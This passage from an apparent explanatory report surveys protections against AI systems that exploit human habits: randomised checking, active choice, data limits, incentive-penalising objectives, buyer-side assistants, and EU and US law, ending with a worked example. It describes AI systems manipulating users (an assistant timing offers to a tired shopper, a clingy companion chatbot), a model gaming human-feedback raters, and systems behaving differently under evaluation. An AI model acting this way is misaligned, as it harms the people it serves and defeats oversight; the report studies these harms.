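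Trials in ordinary use are harder for an AI system to recognise, because the test conversations are the same as any others. A program that only places rewards, like the adversary in the two-square task, cannot recognise a test. But the company running it might recognise an auditor's accounts and show them a different menu, so auditors have reason to ask for real customers' logs as well.

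## What protects people

An audit can reveal that a system exploits habits, but stopping it requires other protections. These can change what the person does, how the options appear, what the system can learn and gain, or what the law allows.

### What people can do for themselves

In matching pennies, a player can make herself impossible to exploit. If she plays heads with probability *q* and the machine plays heads with probability *r*, the machine wins whenever the two match:

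chance the machine wins = *qr* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *r*)

When *q* is one half, the machine's chance of winning is one half whatever it plays. If she plays heads 60 percent of the time, a machine that always plays heads wins 60 percent of rounds. Choosing at random with equal odds guarantees her an even result on average, but it also prevents her from doing better against a machine with obvious habits of its own.

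She needs a real coin, because most people randomise badly. Practice can help if the feedback is detailed enough. In 1986 the psychologist Allen Neuringer showed volunteers how their attempts at random sequences scored on several statistical tests, and after long training the volunteers could pass those tests. The players in Bocharov's experiment saw only their winnings and losses, and did not improve.

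Heads and tails are worth the same in such games, but elsewhere one option is often better, so choosing at random can leave people worse off. Someone who tossed a coin between coffee and tea would often get the wrong drink, and nobody should choose which side of the road to drive on that way. Even in the two-square task, tossing a coin would have stopped the steering, but people would have earned 25 cents on average, about what they earned under RaCaS.

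A person can keep her habits and randomise how closely she checks. Suppose an AI agent gains *G* when she approves a bad request unread and loses *L* when she catches one. If she reads a random share *c* of its requests, a bad request earns the agent

(1 − *c*) × *G* − *c* × *L*

on average, which is negative once *c* is above *G* ÷ (*G* + *L*). If being caught costs nine times what success brings, reading slightly more than one request in ten is enough to remove the incentive. This works only if she can recognise a bad request and if catching one really costs the agent something. An agent that loses nothing when she refuses can simply ask again. Nor is a one-in-ten check much comfort if a single bad request could empty her bank account.

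Watching for a particular habit also helps. In diary studies that Quinn, Wood and colleagues published in 2010, people controlled strong habits best by thinking "don't do it" and looking out for slips. Avoiding the cue helped with temptations but not with strong habits. An experiment suggested that watchfulness blocks the response without weakening the habit, so people have to keep watching. They also have to know which habit to watch for.

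Telling people about a default does little to weaken it. In 2015 Loewenstein and colleagues asked people to complete a hypothetical advance directive, a document that records which treatments a person would want if too ill to speak. They told some people about the preselected option beforehand and others afterwards, with a chance to revise their choices, and the default's effect persisted in both cases. Steffel, Williams and Pogacar reported in 2016 that disclosure left default effects largely intact in their experiments, but that asking people to put their own preferences into words before choosing weakened them. This fits the light-bulb experiments, in which a default worked partly by changing which arguments came to mind first, since telling people that a box is pre-ticked gives them no arguments for the other option.

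The definition of exploitation used here requires that the person be unaware, so a company could disclose a default, keep most of the profit from it, and argue that it exploited no one because its customers knew. But people can know that a box is ticked without knowing how the tick affects their judgement, and those who underestimate their own habits will probably underestimate that effect too.

Training has reduced some errors of reasoning for months. In a 2015 study by Morewedge and colleagues, people played a computer game that let them make biased judgements and then explained the mistakes. The game reduced the biases it covered, which included anchoring and confirmation bias, by about a third immediately and by about a quarter two or three months later. The study measured bias with questionnaires, so it is weak evidence that training would help someone tapping "OK" late at night. Noticing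 a trick helps when the trick is visible, as it did for the drivers who learned to get past an aggressive car and the chatbot users who answered a clingy goodbye with a rebuke and left.

### Changing the menu

Requiring people to make an active choice removes the default, so they can no longer end up with an option by doing nothing. In 2009 the economists Gabriel Carroll, James Choi and colleagues studied a company that made new employees state whether they wanted to join its retirement plan. Initial enrolment was 28 percentage points higher than when employees had to sign up themselves. Active choice is suitable when people want different things, because any single default would be wrong for many of them.

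It also takes everybody's time. Asking is worthwhile, roughly, when

share of people the question rescues × loss each avoids > cost of answering

Suppose one in five subscribers no longer wants a service costing $15 a month and would cancel if asked. Asking every subscriber saves an average of $3 each in the first month. If the question takes 30 seconds and a subscriber's time is worth $20 an hour, answering takes about 17 cents' worth of time. If a question about a different setting would save one person in five only 5 cents, the average saving is 1 cent and asking does more harm than good. This calculation also leaves out that each extra prompt makes people less likely to read the next one.

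A *cooling-off period* lets people decide again once the cue has gone. EU consumers can withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. But people must act to use this right, and American sellers surveyed for a 2014 study by the law professor Jeff Sovern reported that customers seldom used such rights. The subscription model of Einav and colleagues may explain why. If a customer has an 18 percent chance of being attentive in any month, she has only about a 9 percent chance within two weeks. She is probably more attentive than that just after buying, but if a free trial turns into a paid plan on day 30, the 14-day right has already expired.

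Easy cancellation helps people who know they are paying but find it too much trouble to cancel. It does nothing for those who have forgotten they are paying, and Einav could not cleanly separate the two groups using card records. Requiring companies to make cancelling simple and to occasionally ask customers whether they want to stay would help both groups.

### Limiting what the system knows

A system cannot use a personal habit that it has no record of. A company could delete behavioural histories after 30 days, or keep them for deliveries and refunds without giving them to the model that chooses offers.

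Deleting personal data protects people unevenly. A 30-day limit on storage would hide habits that emerge slowly in the data, such as going to the gym, but an app that someone opens forty times a day would still have 1,200 openings to learn from. The limit would also do little to protect habits that most people share, and it would stop a grocery assistant from remembering that a customer always forgets the milk.

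### Changing what the system gains

Designers can instead leave the records alone and change the score. Micah Carroll, Anca Dragan and colleagues proposed one way in 2022, in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They train a model on past interactions to predict how users' preferences would change under a new recommender, before anyone deploys it. They then compare this with a change they consider safe, such as the one that would happen without the system's interference, and penalise the difference:

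score = engagement − λ × (distance from the safe change)

In simulations, recommenders trained this way avoided manipulating users and still kept them engaged. Someone has to choose λ, which sets the trade-off, and decide what counts as a safe change. With a large λ, the system would stop introducing people to music they might come to love.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt took a different approach the same year in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They mark some part of the world, such as a user's preferences, as "delicate", and give the agent no credit for rewards that it obtains by changing that part. Write *a* for the agent's action, *a*₀ for a neutral action, *U*(*a*) for the user's tastes after action *a*, and *R* for the reward:

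ordinary score = *R*(*a*, *U*(*a*))

path-specific score = *R*(*a*, *U*(*a*₀))

The second line gives the reward the action would bring if the user's tastes were what they would be after the neutral action. In this invented example, a feed picks one item today and earns a point for each click today and tomorrow. The neutral action is showing ordinary news.

| Shown today | Clicks today | Clicks tomorrow | Ordinary score | Path-specific score |
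|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary news | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Outrage | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Introduction to jazz | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

Outrage gets the highest ordinary score because a user who has acquired a taste for it clicks more tomorrow. The path-specific score counts tomorrow's clicks as 0.5 in every row, so the feed shows ordinary news instead. This also rules out jazz, because the formula does not distinguish between tastes the user will be glad of and tastes she will regret.

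A system can still change people's tastes after its incentive to do so is removed. If outrage got 0.6 clicks today, the feed would show it for those clicks and change her tastes as a side effect. A penalty for changing her tastes would at least count that effect against the system.

Both methods miss much of the problem, because a system can exploit a habit without changing any preference. The traveller who skims past a ticked insurance box wants the same things afterwards as before. To protect her, a designer would have to treat her inattention as delicate too, and credit the system for each sale only at the rate at which she would say yes if asked plainly. If skimmers accept the insurance 40 percent of the time with the box ticked and 15 percent when asked plainly, the site's system gets credit for 15 percent either way, so ticking the box gains it nothing. The company could measure the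 15 percent by asking a random group plainly. But the system would also gain nothing from a design that got skimmers to notice insurance they needed. So far the evidence for both methods comes from simulated users and agents, and a company that profits from the ticked box has little reason to try either.

### An assistant on the buyer's side

A user could have her own AI assistant deal with the seller's. It would read every screen, compare every price and cancel forgotten subscriptions, and it has no habit of tapping the coloured button. This could work well for subscriptions in particular, because the problem there is that nobody checks them.

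But assistants have regularities of their own. *SusBench*, a test of AI agents on doctored websites, found that both agents and people were especially susceptible to preselected options, trick wording and hidden information. People's habits differ, but if millions of buyers use the same assistant, a seller who finds one weakness can exploit it on all of them. An assistant that learns from its user's past orders may also repeat the purchases she makes out of habit. It protects her only if it acts in her interest, which is doubtful when it is funded by commissions. Sellers may also try to block such assistants. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over an agent that shopped on its site.

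### What the EU's AI Act prohibits

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act prohibits harmful manipulation. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, published in February 2025, break it into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Somebody puts the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
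3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair the ability to make an informed decision and so cause a decision the person would not otherwise have taken.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also applies only if there is material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but the person's ability to make an informed decision need not be impaired. Fines for breaking either rule can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

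The guidelines are not binding, but they clarify how the rule applies to trained systems. The rule can cover manipulation that nobody intended. The European Commission gives the example of a system that learns manipulative techniques because they "game" reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is close to what Wen and colleagues' model did to its raters. Merely incidental manipulation falls outside the rule if the provider took suitable precautions. A system that behaves well under evaluation and misbehaves afterwards can count as deceptive. When manipulation is tailored to one person, authorities may judge its effect on that person instead of on an average member of a group.

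Significant harm is the hardest condition to meet. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Authorities should consider its severity, how it accumulates, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether it lasts. Short-lived, reversible effects may not qualify unless they are frequent. Under the guidelines, a companion chatbot with a humanlike design that only increases engagement is unlikely to cause such harm, but one that makes users emotionally dependent may. The guidelines exclude loneliness from the vulnerabilities in Article 5(1)(b) because anyone can be lonely, though exploiting it may still fall under Article 5(1)(a). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the overall threshold as high and partly subjective.

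The prohibitions have applied since February 2025, but authorities could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, so there is little record of enforcement. In May 2026, before enforcement could begin, the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) concluded that the prohibitions already cover the most harmful AI-enabled dark patterns and addictive designs. The Commission promised to monitor these practices and companion chatbots.

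### Europe's rules on interfaces

Under Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, an online platform may not deceive or manipulate people through how it designs, organises or operates its interface. Nor may the interface materially weaken, by any other means, their ability to make "free and informed decisions", as quoted in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. A breach does not require significant harm. The Act's *Recital 67* covers dark patterns that distort choices "either on purpose or in effect", so a pattern that emerged from an AI system's training could qualify.

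However, the second paragraph of Article 25 excludes practices that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or the EU's data protection regulation already covers, and those laws cover most selling and most use of personal data. The directive has advantages for consumers because it also requires no significant harm, and a regulator has only to show that a practice is likely to change an average consumer's decision. The EU's highest court has held that even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts that decision, which could help the runner whose assistant praised the sponsored headphones without lying.

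Neither law has ended dark patterns. Mohanlal (2025) investigated Facebook, Snapchat, TikTok, Shein, Zalando and Booking.com for the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom. The study found that Facebook made it extremely complicated to delete an account, and that Shein used more false scarcity and pressure than the other shops. Because a campaign group chose what to look for, the findings show that dark patterns persist but not how common they are.

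On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. Article 10 would extend the ban on manipulative interfaces from platforms to every trader with an online interface, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). An annex would list designs that are banned in all circumstances, and the Commission could add to the list without a new law. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the proposal also counts continued use of a service as a commercial decision. Consumer law could then cover designs that take people's time but not their money. Benton (2026) reports in *EU plans crackdown on unfair online practices* that a separate enforcement reform would allow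 fines of up to 6 percent of global turnover.

For features such as autoplay, endless scrolling and streaks, companies would mostly have to provide an off switch. The Commission considered having these features off by default but decided against it, partly because that would disrupt business models. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) objects in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that this leaves people to protect themselves and may repeat the history of cookie banners. She works for European Digital Rights, which has campaigned for stricter rules, but the research on defaults supports her, because a feature that starts switched on is a default, and the people who most need to turn it off are scrolling out of habit.

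The proposal is also cautious about personalisation. Its limits on harmful personalised prices would protect only minors and vulnerable people, and only when the trader is reasonably sure that a customer is one of them, which traders would have no duty to find out. In its impact assessment, the Commission favoured a broader ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but the corresponding article does not appear to contain one, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. Sibony and colleagues leave open whether the proposal protects people well when AI agents are involved. Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions, and the rules would not apply until 12 months after the law enters into force.

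### American cases and state laws

The United States has no general ban on manipulative interfaces. The Federal Trade Commission instead relies on its power over unfair and deceptive practices and on a 2010 law about online subscriptions. That law requires clear terms, informed consent and a simple way to cancel.

In 2023 the FTC accused Amazon of using methods that the two laws forbid to sign people up for Prime, its paid membership, and to keep them there. Members who wanted to cancel online had to get through four pages, six clicks and fifteen options. Amazon employees called this process "Iliad", after Homer's long poem about the Trojan War. Amazon settled in September 2025 without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds to an estimated 35 million customers, or about $43 each. It must also offer a clear button for declining Prime and make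 cancelling easy.

The penalty was the largest ever for breaking an FTC rule, yet the whole settlement equals less than 6 percent of Amazon's total subscription revenue in 2024. Whether it deters other companies depends on how often they expect to be caught. The FTC had also written a general "click to cancel" rule, but a federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025 because the agency had skipped a required step.

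Some states now regulate companion chatbots. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users that they are not talking to a person, both at the start and at least every three hours after that. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires a similar safety protocol. It also requires operators to remind users they know are minors every three hours to take a break. People injured by a violation of the California law can sue.

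These laws barely address the tactics described earlier. Jessie's hint that the user would miss something worked after five minutes of chat, long before any three-hour reminder would appear, and it worked on people who knew Jessie was a chatbot. An early version of the California bill would have restricted rewards at unpredictable intervals, but legislators removed that provision.

### One evening routine under all these rules

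Suppose a woman in Lyon uses an online shop's AI assistant. On weeknights she checks the next day's delivery at about half past ten, once her children are asleep, and often accepts the first thing the assistant suggests. She has never noticed this habit. The assistant, trained on sales, has learned to hold its offers until then. She accepts 30 percent of them at that hour and 8 percent of comparable offers at noon. The difference costs her about €40 a month, mostly for things she later regrets buying.

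Her case under Article 5(1)(a) starts well. The guidelines call a system manipulative if it secretly infers consumers' emotions and offers them higher-priced products when they are most likely to buy. Her assistant infers a routine instead of a mood, but the technique is much the same, and it does not matter that nobody intended it. The gap between 30 and 8 percent is evidence of distortion, though a regulator would want to rule out that she just prefers to shop at night.

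The case probably fails on harm. She loses €480 a year, which is unpleasant but may not be significant. A regulator could point to the number of customers affected and their combined losses, but the guidelines also require the effect on individuals to be material and significant in each case. Article 5(1)(b) might apply if she were deep in debt and the assistant exploited that, but being tired at half past ten is not a disability or a social situation.

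| Other rule | How it might apply to her |
|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Probably not, because consumer law already covers the practice |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | The best option now, but the usual test asks about an average consumer, who may not share her routine |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 10 | A good fit if timing an offer counts as "operating" an interface, but still only a proposal |
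| US subscription law | No, because these are single purchases |
| FTC's power over unfair practices | Possibly, since small losses to many people can count as substantial if they cannot reasonably avoid them |
| State laws on companion chatbots | No, because a shop's assistant is not a companion |

She is unlikely to complain under any of them, because she doesn't know about the routine or its use, and the shop holds the records that would show both. A regulator could ask the shop to send some customers the same offers at random hours and compare what they buy and return. The shop could also hold whatever she accepts late at night in her basket and ask her again at breakfast, which would delay the sale by a few hours if she still wants it.
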